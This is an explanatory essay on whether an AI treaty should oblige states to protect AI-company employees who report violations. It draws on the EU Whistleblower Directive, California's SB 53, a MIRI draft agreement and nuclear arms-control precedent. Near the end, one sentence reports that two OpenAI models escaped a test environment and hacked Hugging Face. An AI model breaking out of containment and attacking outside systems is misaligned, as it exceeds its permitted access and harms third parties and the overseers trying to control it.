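# Should an AI Treaty Require National Laws Protecting AI Company Employees Who Report Violations?

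## How a treaty duty would reach an employee at an AI company

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work, whether to someone inside the organisation or outside it. Many countries ban retaliation, which is any harm done to a worker for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and those that take the most computing power to train, might limit what companies may train or require them to declare it. Because the treaty would be an agreement between governments, each government would have to pass its own law, called an implementing statute, to bind the companies on its territory. The open question is whether the treaty should require each of these statutes to protect employees who report violations.

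### From the treaty to the engineer

Suppose a treaty obliges each member state to collect a declaration of every large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. One state passes a statute requiring companies to file these declarations with a national authority. One company's declaration lists three runs. An engineer who maintains the company's computing cluster sees from the logs that the declaration omits a fourth run, larger than the others. The authority has no reason to look for it. The engineer has signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker to reveal specified information, and owns company equity that has not fully vested. The omission may have an innocent explanation, perhaps that the company's lawyers decided the run was exempt, but the engineer doubts it.

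A treaty's duties fall on the state, and in many countries, including Britain, courts will not enforce a treaty until the legislature has turned it into national law. That law can forbid an AI company to retaliate, override its non-disclosure agreements for certain reports and name an authority to receive those reports. The company then has to change its contracts and instruct its managers. If it still dismisses an employee for making such a report, the employee can sue under that law in a national court. If the state never passes such a law, the employee has no case to bring, though other governments can complain to the treaty body, the international organisation that would oversee compliance.

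The European Union already uses a chain of this kind for other subjects. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to write its contents into national law. It sets minimum standards, so a state may give whistleblowers more protection than the directive demands, but may not use the directive as grounds for reducing the protection it already gives. States had until 17 December 2021 to pass their laws and had to send the texts to the European Commission. They had two more years to require companies with 50 to 249 workers to open an internal reporting channel. The directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, nuclear safety, public health and network security. A technician in Lyon who loses a job over such a report relies on French law in a French court.

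Treaties are often looser than this. One example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes the duty to bring national law into line with the treaty as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Governments may rely on laws they already have. For private companies outside government work, the report allows administrative or even voluntary measures instead of new legislation. Each party declares how it will treat such companies, and the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* already differ. Norway promises to apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only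 "other appropriate measures". Under terms like these, a state could respond to a general clause on whistleblowers by encouraging companies to adopt a code of conduct, and the engineer would have no claim to bring in court.

### A statute written for AI companies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, shows how a domestic law can impose duties on AI companies and protect their employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It binds frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers that,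 together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and run an anonymous channel for employees' reports, with a monthly update to the person who reported. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from these larger developers for each violation of the reporting and framework rules. A separate chapter, added to California's Labor Code, forbids all frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

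SB 53 does not implement a treaty. If the United States joined a treaty with this duty, the duty would fall on the federal government, which would have to enact a statute or show that state laws were enough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against AI insiders who report specific kinds of misconduct.

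### The parts of an anti-retaliation law

Any national law protecting employees who report violations has to specify who is protected, which reports are covered, who can receive them, and what happens if an employer retaliates. A gap in any of these can leave an employee unprotected.

The directive's personal scope, meaning the group of people it protects, includes contractors, former staff and job applicants. SB 53's new chapter covers only employees with particular safety responsibilities. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running might therefore be protected by the directive but not by that chapter.

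The material scope is the set of subjects that a report may concern. The treaty changes the engineer's position here even before any whistleblower provisions are written. Once the implementing statute makes declarations compulsory, leaving out a run is illegal, so a report about it clearly concerns a breach of law. Both model laws use a test of reasonable belief, which protects a reporter who had good grounds at the time even if the report proves mistaken. The engineer would therefore keep the protection if the fourth run did fall under an exemption. Someone who knowingly makes a false report would not be protected, and the directive requires states to penalise such reports.

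Protection also depends on who receives the report. A report can go through an internal channel, to a manager or a compliance office, or through an external one, to a public authority. SB 53 covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem. The directive lets a worker go straight to the competent national authority, but protects disclosure to the public only under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report. The engineer could therefore be protected for sending the logs to a regulator but not for sending them to a newspaper. A report that meets the conditions on subject, belief and recipient is a protected disclosure, but someone competent still has to read it. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, considers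 an agency with the power to act on reports as important as the protections themselves.

Remedies decide whether the rest has any force. A company that dismisses the engineer will hardly give the report as its reason; it will point to missed deadlines or a reorganisation. Since the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives, both model laws use burden shifting, which makes the employer prove a lawful cause once the worker has shown a link to the report:

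- Under SB 53 the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.
- Under the directive the worker need only show that there was a report and that harm followed. The court presumes that one caused the other, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds.

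Both laws also provide for temporary court orders while a case is pending, which matters to an employee who has just lost their salary. A California judge considering such an order must weigh the chilling effect on other employees as well as the harm to the employee who sued. SB 53 lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins, and the directive requires full compensation.

An anti-retaliation law aims only to leave the reporter no worse off than before. A reward scheme gives people a reason to come forward, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing them. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays some informants a share of the penalties their information helps it collect. Neither SB 53 nor the directive offers a reward, though the directive lets states give reporters financial assistance during legal proceedings. A treaty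 could require protection and leave rewards to each state.

A company policy is also weaker because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it and is the first to decide whether anyone has broken it. If the engineer's own managers left out the fourth run, a promise from those managers gives the engineer little protection. But law and company policy can work together. SB 53 requires the larger developers to run an anonymous channel, which had previously been a matter of company policy.

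### Why AI employees asked for protection

Much of the demand for whistleblower protection came from inside the companies. On 4 June 2024, after news of the restrictive agreements that OpenAI put to departing staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Right to Warn (2024). They argued that as long as governments lack effective oversight of these companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave too little protection because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

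The second complaint was accurate at the time, at least for the United States. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, written by the Whistleblowing International Network before SB 53, found that AI employees had no dedicated protection and had to rely on patchy state laws or try to present a safety concern as a securities matter. According to Bloomberg Government, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies, but only if the report concerns securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. Under that law, the engineer would have to argue that the missing run had deceived investors, even though the engineer's actual concern was that it had deceived the government.

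A treaty would do more to address the complaint that whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct than the complaint about confidentiality agreements. Each duty in an implementing statute would make some risky conduct illegal, so even a traditional whistleblower law would begin to cover reports of it. Reports of dangers that the treaty's drafters did not foresee would remain unprotected unless the statute also covered reports of danger where no law was broken. Confidentiality agreements would remain in force unless the statute expressly overrode them. The letter asked for less than either of these provisions. It asked companies to commit to a set of principles, the first of which was not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit. Its thirteen signatures show that some of the people best placed to see a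 violation expected retaliation for reporting it, though not how many violations go unreported.

### Existing AI treaties

No AI treaty in force obliges states to protect whistleblowers. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, to take effect. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May, and no date of entry into force.

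Ratification by more states would not help the engineer much. The convention's chapter on implementation covers discrimination, the rights of children and people with disabilities, public consultation, digital literacy and existing human rights protections, but not whistleblowers. They appear only in the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. There the Council of Europe calls protection from retaliation "one option, in some cases" for overseeing AI, and refers readers to its 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers. The convention also exempts activities related to a state's national security interests. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a secret training run for an unreleased model might well fall outside the treaty. Private researchers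 have drafted an agreement on superintelligence, but it binds no state.

A proposal for a stronger clause came only after the negotiators had finished. In March 2024 they sent their draft to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, which asked the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. In April, a month before the ministers adopted the convention, a committee of the Assembly unanimously backed a draft opinion with proposed amendments. One of these, set out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), was a new article that would have obliged every party to take "appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers" where AI activities could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final convention has no such article. Even the proposed article was a single sentence that left each state to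 decide who would count as a whistleblower, where they could report and what a court could do about a dismissal.

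## The case for requiring detailed protections in every member state

Those who find the Assembly committee's single sentence too weak want the treaty to spell out what protection means, because governments that distrust one another will depend partly on insiders to reveal cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a detailed clause of this kind. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10^24 operations (a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53), and allow clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips only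 in monitored facilities. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A milder treaty that only required companies to declare their training runs could still adopt the whistleblower clause.

Other researchers also want insiders protected. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds whistleblower protections in five. However, two of the five come from MIRI, and a proposal can include such protections without specifying what national law must contain.

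### Article X of the superintelligence draft

The clause, the second paragraph of Article X, covers anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. The draft names employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help with the report or are at risk because of it. The engineer who noticed the missing fourth run would qualify, since false declarations are among the listed violations. So would a technician at the company that supplied the chips. The clause also covers reports of any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if it breaks no rule. This partly addresses the open letter's complaint about dangers that no law covers, but only for the worst of them.

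Member states must "prohibit and prevent" retaliation. Employers carry out some of the banned acts, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and withholding benefits. Others are mostly in the hands of governments, including criminal prosecution, visa cancellation and imprisonment. A state would therefore have to restrain its own prosecutors and immigration officers as well as its companies. The duty to prevent retaliation is also stricter than a duty to take "appropriate measures", because a government that passed a good law but did nothing while a company retaliated against an informant would still be in breach.

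The draft would void any contract term that limits a protected disclosure, explicitly including terms in NDAs and non-disparagement agreements (which forbid workers from criticising the company). Once national law put this into effect, the company could not use the NDA to punish the engineer for the report.

The treaty body must run secure and confidential reporting channels, with the option of anonymity, and each state must set up a national channel that connects to them. An engineer who trusted neither the company nor the national authority could report directly to the treaty body. Both the body and the states must protect the informant's identity, and disclosing it without authorisation breaches the treaty. This protection is in tension with another paragraph of Article X, which requires the treaty body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China.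 The article contains no exception for informants' names. Because those two countries host most frontier AI development, a report about a secret government project could reach the government that runs it.

Finally, the draft requires states to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families. It leaves out financial rewards, which Scher and colleagues think could add to the incentive to report but might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

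### The lesson drawn from nuclear treaties

The main argument for putting detailed protections in the AI treaty comes from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, its safeguards system encourages insiders to report and gives them channels for doing so. But neither that treaty nor the safeguards protect informants if their own government retaliates. Informants must rely on national law, and a government hiding a weapons programme has little reason to pass a law that protects them. Article X of the AI treaty is meant to close that gap.

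The proposal is much older than AI treaties. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) made it for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. He argued that inspection technology would never be quite reliable enough, because even a few hidden bombs could let a state blackmail others. Citizens would have to fill the gap by reporting violations to an international authority. Rotblat wanted the treaty to include a specific clause making such reporting a right and a civic duty under each country's own law, so that it no longer counted as treason.

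Rotblat was reviving ideas from the late 1950s. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had proposed barring every nation from penalising, directly or indirectly, anyone who informed the United Nations of a violation, and giving informants rewards and asylum. Lewis Bohn went further, proposing that every participating government make it a crime to hide knowledge of a violation. Article X is milder than Bohn's plan because it protects people who report violations without punishing those who stay silent.

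Rotblat answered the objection that such a clause intrudes on sovereignty by saying that every treaty requires states to give up some. He conceded that reporting was generally thought likely to fail in dictatorships, but argued that a state like Saddam Hussein's Iraq would face a dilemma. If it refused to join, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted the bomb and would impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its soil, which would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This reply is convincing about a state that refuses to sign, but less so about one that signs, passes the required law and then quietly jails people who use it.

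Rotblat also cited a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. At least half of the people interviewed said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, including 84% of scientists and engineers and 69% of everyone else. The poll suggests that technical staff may be more willing than most to report, but the question was hypothetical and respondents had no job at stake, so it is weak evidence of how many would actually report.

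### Whistleblowers as a layer of verification

Rotblat's case depended on technical inspection falling slightly short. The shortfall is much larger for AI because most of the inspection technology does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could build. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

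Verification methods that rely on people could be ready much sooner than most others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a whistleblower programme would take less than a year to set up, while the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first. If governments wanted a treaty quickly, perhaps after a serious accident, they might have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers at first.

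Whistleblowers would remain useful after the hardware arrived, because defeating it would take people. A state that wanted to fool the chips might need engineers to design a hidden flaw, technicians to tamper with machines, or chip factory staff to swap in an altered design. Many employees could report an altered design. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would by default know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it has to pass several rounds of approval.

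Informants may also be able to reveal data centres that are too small for satellites to detect. Satellites reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be over 60 times the limit in the superintelligence draft but still too small for satellites to find reliably. Research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to uncover covert projects and expects them, along with intelligence gathering, to be the most effective.

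The ranking is an informal judgement, and nobody has tried any of this on an AI treaty. Baker and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Still, the argument explains why supporters want protection in every member state, since this layer of verification works properly only in countries that protect their informants.

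It also bears on who should have protection. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about different kinds of violation:

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a training run or a deployed model | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; executives and officials who ordered the deception; anyone who tampered with monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work; executives and officials; anyone who tampered with monitoring equipment; staff who manage the computing cluster |
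| A hidden data centre | Researchers and engineers; executives and officials; anyone who diverted chips; builders, maintenance workers and security guards; suppliers of chips and energy; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The omitted fourth run belongs in the second row, and the engineer who found it belongs to the last group named in that row. SB 53's new chapter might not protect that engineer, and it would be even less likely to protect a security guard or an electricity supplier. A treaty that told states only to "protect whistleblowers" would allow a law that narrow.

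### How likely a report would be

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the names credited in the papers on three models. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 people, including 85 core contributors; Meta's Llama 3 paper credits 529, including 222 core contributors; and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper credits 1,254, including 712 core contributors. The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as data centre staff and suppliers. Chinese developers tend to credit fewer people. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3, 177 contributors for Qwen3 and 168 authors for Kimi K2.

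Suppose that n people know about a violation, and that each has the same probability p of reporting it at some point, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises as n grows. The table applies this formula to the core contributor counts and to a secret group of five.

| People who know | Chance of a report if p is 1% | Chance of a report if p is 0.1% |
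|---|---|---|
| 5 (a small secret group) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 85 (GPT-4) | 57% | 8% |
| 222 (Llama 3) | 89% | 20% |
| 712 (Gemini) | 99.9% | 51% |

Legal protection is supposed to raise p, the chance that any one person in the group reports a violation. If it doubled p from 1% to 2%, the chance of a report would rise from 57% to 82% for a group of 85, but only from 5% to 10% for a group of five. A good law therefore raises the chance of a report most when a violation needs a mid-sized team. Even a moderate chance of exposure might deter a government from trying, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) argues that an international programme would make breaking an AI agreement less attractive for this reason.

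The 1% is only an illustration, and it may be too high. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same expression to model how long groups can keep secrets. It estimated p from three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, and the results ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. These are minimum values, because Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that lowered them, such as that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew. But even with the highest estimate, 85 insiders would produce only about a 2% chance of exposure each year.

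The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful too. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the same lawyers, hold shares in the same company and see what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose the company has an even chance of convincing the whole team that the hidden run is legal, in which case nobody reports it, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 85 people reports falls from 57% to 41%. One person's report can also encourage others, but by then the authority already has its first report.

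A careful violator would also keep n small by compartmentalising the work, so that most people see only a harmless part of it. A state could choose the few who see the whole for their loyalty and then watch them. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could ask staff to check the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. Someone who does not know about a violation may still know facts that contradict the declaration. The engineer in the example does not know why the fourth run is missing but can still see that the declaration is wrong. Baker and colleagues doubt, though, that such checks would be enough against a major effort to keep staff loyal and uninformed.

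Automation could shrink the group further. The three contributor counts come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and AI systems now do a growing share of the same work. Scher expects that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Executives, builders and maintenance staff would probably remain, so automation weakens the argument more for secret research than for secret data centres.

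### Would companies move to the weakest jurisdiction?

Another argument for covering every member state is that a company could otherwise put its most sensitive work in a state with weak whistleblower protections, much as companies shift profits to tax havens. Staff there would have more to lose by reporting, and strong laws elsewhere would mostly protect people who had nothing to report.

The way AI companies operate makes this possible. Scher and colleagues explain another article of their draft with the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft would also approve sales of AI chips between member states by default, although the treaty body would track each chip.

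Even so, the argument is weak if it depends on companies moving. Shipping chips abroad does not usually change the employment law that covers the engineers who stay behind. The company would have to move the people who know about the violation, or hire new ones, and either would be expensive and easy to notice. Compartmentalising the work at home would be cheaper. Companies choosing a site would probably also care more about electricity, skilled staff and a friendly government than about whistleblower law. And a common standard does not bind countries outside the treaty, where protection may be worst. For those countries, the superintelligence draft relies on a presumption against selling them AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

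A better version of the argument applies even if nobody moves. Governments join a treaty like this to gain assurance about each other. If American engineers had strong protection and Chinese engineers had none, China would be more likely to learn of American violations than the United States would be to learn of Chinese ones. A government that protects its whistleblowers well risks having its violations exposed more than its rivals do, so it may refuse to go first. A shared minimum standard would remove that disadvantage if the laws worked in practice.

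This reasoning applies most strongly to the few states that have frontier AI companies, large data centres or important chip suppliers. In other states the duty would achieve less, but it would also affect few employers, and the remote worker in the example might live in one of them.

### What the draft leaves out

Article X is detailed, but it gives a dismissed employee no remedy. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty, and the draft's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, decides how to respond. The council can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states take protective action. These measures all target the offending state. The draft has no provisions for reinstatement or damages and no burden-shifting rule.

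A state could therefore ban retaliation, set a small fine for it and leave the engineer to prove the company's motive. Other governments could complain that this did not "prevent" retaliation, but would be unlikely to start a dispute between major powers over one person's job.

The omission is easy to repair. Article IX of the same draft requires each state to enact or amend its laws as necessary to penalise prohibited research, and Article X could require the same for whistleblower remedies. SB 53 and the EU directive already contain usable wording. Without such a requirement, the engineer would have a right under the treaty but might still be unable to win a case in a national court.

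## The case for leaving protection to each state

Adding remedies to Article X would commit states to rules on evidence, reinstatement and damages, which most countries set in their own employment law. A government could object to that and still want whistleblowers protected. It could argue that the treaty should state a general aim, such as protecting people who report violations, and let each state choose how to achieve it. A stronger version of the argument is that the treaty should have no whistleblower clause, because a clause would do more harm than good or because other sources of information would work better.

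### A common aim with national means

Different laws can protect the same worker about equally well. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". California wrote a narrower chapter for safety staff at frontier developers. New York would breach a treaty that required a dedicated AI whistleblower law, while California would comply, even though New York's approach may protect more of a company's staff.

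In California too, a general section of the Labor Code already forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53's duties on developers are legally binding, so any employee who reports a breach of them has whistleblower protection. The same reasoning would apply to a statute implementing the treaty, so the engineer could rely on the general law to report the fourth run despite not being safety staff. In a state with a law like California's, the treaty might not need a whistleblower clause to protect this report.

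Other states may have no law protecting these employees, and they may be the states whose compliance most worries other governments. If the treaty set only a general aim, those governments would have little to hold them to. But a treaty can set a minimum standard without prescribing the form of the law. It could specify who must be protected, for which reports and with what recourse, and let each state provide this through its labour code, a special statute or a tribunal. The EU directive on whistleblowers already works roughly this way. The treaty could also require each government to explain to the treaty body how a dismissed engineer would bring a claim. The argument for setting only a general aim is therefore a good one against dictating the form of national law, but a weak one against a minimum standard.

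### What SB 53's opponents objected to

The industry fought SB 53's duties to publish safety plans and report incidents harder than its whistleblower protection. The bill contained only whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster when the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) considered it in April 2025. The committee received no timely opposition, even though that draft did not limit protection to safety staff. Trade groups may have overlooked a small bill. They sent their opposition letters after Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had added the safety-plan and reporting duties.

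By September the bill's registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

Most of the objections did not concern whistleblowers. In a letter printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, the Chamber of Progress complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that companies would have to plan for speculative harms, and that transparency reports could expose business secrets. It mentioned whistleblowers once, as people who might interpret the definition subjectively. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the bill to target risky models instead of large companies. They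 also argued that publishing cybersecurity details would help attackers, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

This second group also objected to the whistleblower part. In July it warned that employees could abuse the protection at the expense of a company's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. It said even a rule limited to staff who assess or manage critical risk could cover anyone who tests models. It opposed defining contractors as employees, because this could cause disputes about their status later. Instead it suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would include both. Legislators went further and removed contractors from the protection. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes made to address opposition.

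In September the same group argued that SB 53 needlessly rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. The group said existing law set a clear standard by protecting people who reported illegal acts, whereas researchers working on something new might disagree about what counts as a danger.

The complaint about singling out one industry is weak. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws and found that aviation, motor vehicles and railways have their own whistleblower rules, which cover contractors and hazards that break no law. The claim that existing law was enough is also doubtful, because an expert group convened by Governor Newsom had already pointed out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. The point about clear lines is stronger, but it matters less for a treaty, because whether a company declared a training run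 is mostly a question of fact.

OpenAI raised a different objection, mainly to duplicate and inconsistent rules. This is a reason to prefer one international standard to many national ones. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California on the company's behalf to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter does not mention whistleblowers.

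OpenAI has since moved towards supporting stricter regulation. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It wanted mandatory monitoring of models during development and tighter security, but neither request concerned employees who report violations.

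### Would reports leak secrets?

A company might accept a duty to declare its training runs but still fear what an employee could hand over to prove a declaration false. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying to train it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had warned that insiders could reveal proprietary information.

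Giving more people access to secrets carries a risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But these incidents involved outsiders who had been given access, whereas a whistleblower already has it. Someone who wants to steal weights also gains nothing from a law that protects reports to a regulator.

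Evidence of a violation also need not be very sensitive. The engineer could prove the omission with a few log entries. SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law, and before sharing the reports, officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A treaty could require similar safeguards, though trade secret law raises further questions.

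The security objection is much stronger against reports to an international body. Under the superintelligence draft's sharing rule, an American engineer's report could give a Chinese agency details of an American company's methods. But a treaty can protect reports to national authorities without giving other countries access to them.

### Cost and weak complaints

Safety rules can be expensive. OpenAI said that its stricter security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements would be hardest on smaller developers, who would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology.

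Whistleblower protection costs much less. A company that does not retaliate spends little to comply with a ban on retaliation, apart from defending the occasional lawsuit. A reporting channel needs staff, but SB 53 requires one only from the larger developers. The bill's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes.

The concern that protection encourages weak complaints is harder to dismiss. Gandhi argued that if too many people are protected, many more might use that protection unfairly against companies. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, replied that the broadest scope best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Neither gave figures. Experiments on mistaken reports offer some evidence. California should provide more, because its Attorney General must publish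 anonymised summaries of employees' reports each year from 1 January 2027.

Reports of treaty violations would also be easier to check than warnings about broader dangers. A regulator may need months to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, but it can check a report of an undeclared training run against the company's logs and electricity use. If weak complaints are the main worry, a treaty could begin by protecting employees who report specific violations and let each state decide whether to protect those who report broader dangers.

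### Informing on one's own country

Governments may see a whistleblower clause as an invitation for their citizens to inform on them. An offer of asylum to another country's scientists could look like recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. If a government refused to sign because of the clause, the other members would lose the inspections and chip tracking it might otherwise have accepted.

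Legislators already tend to exclude government activity from AI laws. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably want a similar exception.

Treaty drafters could meet much of the sovereignty objection by protecting only employees who report a company's violations to that company's own government. Such a clause would help the government enforce its own law, and it would look like ordinary employment protection. But it would do little about a secret state project or a company that broke the rules with official approval, and those are the cases in which other governments most need an informant. Sovereignty is therefore a serious objection to asylum and international reporting channels, but not to a ban on retaliation by companies.

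### Could other sources replace employees?

The last argument for leaving out the clause is that governments could learn more from company commitments and outside experts than from employees who decide to speak up.

Published company policies are the least demanding alternative. A regulator can use them to see what a company has promised and who is responsible, including for work that a given employee never sees. But they are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The frameworks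 are not whistleblowing policies, so the scores do not measure protection from retaliation, but they do show how much freedom companies tend to keep when they write their own rules.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further, because companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should promote a healthy attitude to risk among their staff, for example by telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and by not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which many employees could not assess as a whole. But a company can decline to sign, and the code does not itself give a dismissed worker a claim in court. The framework also would not reveal a run that the company had decided to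 hide.

Outside evaluators can inspect AI companies directly. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

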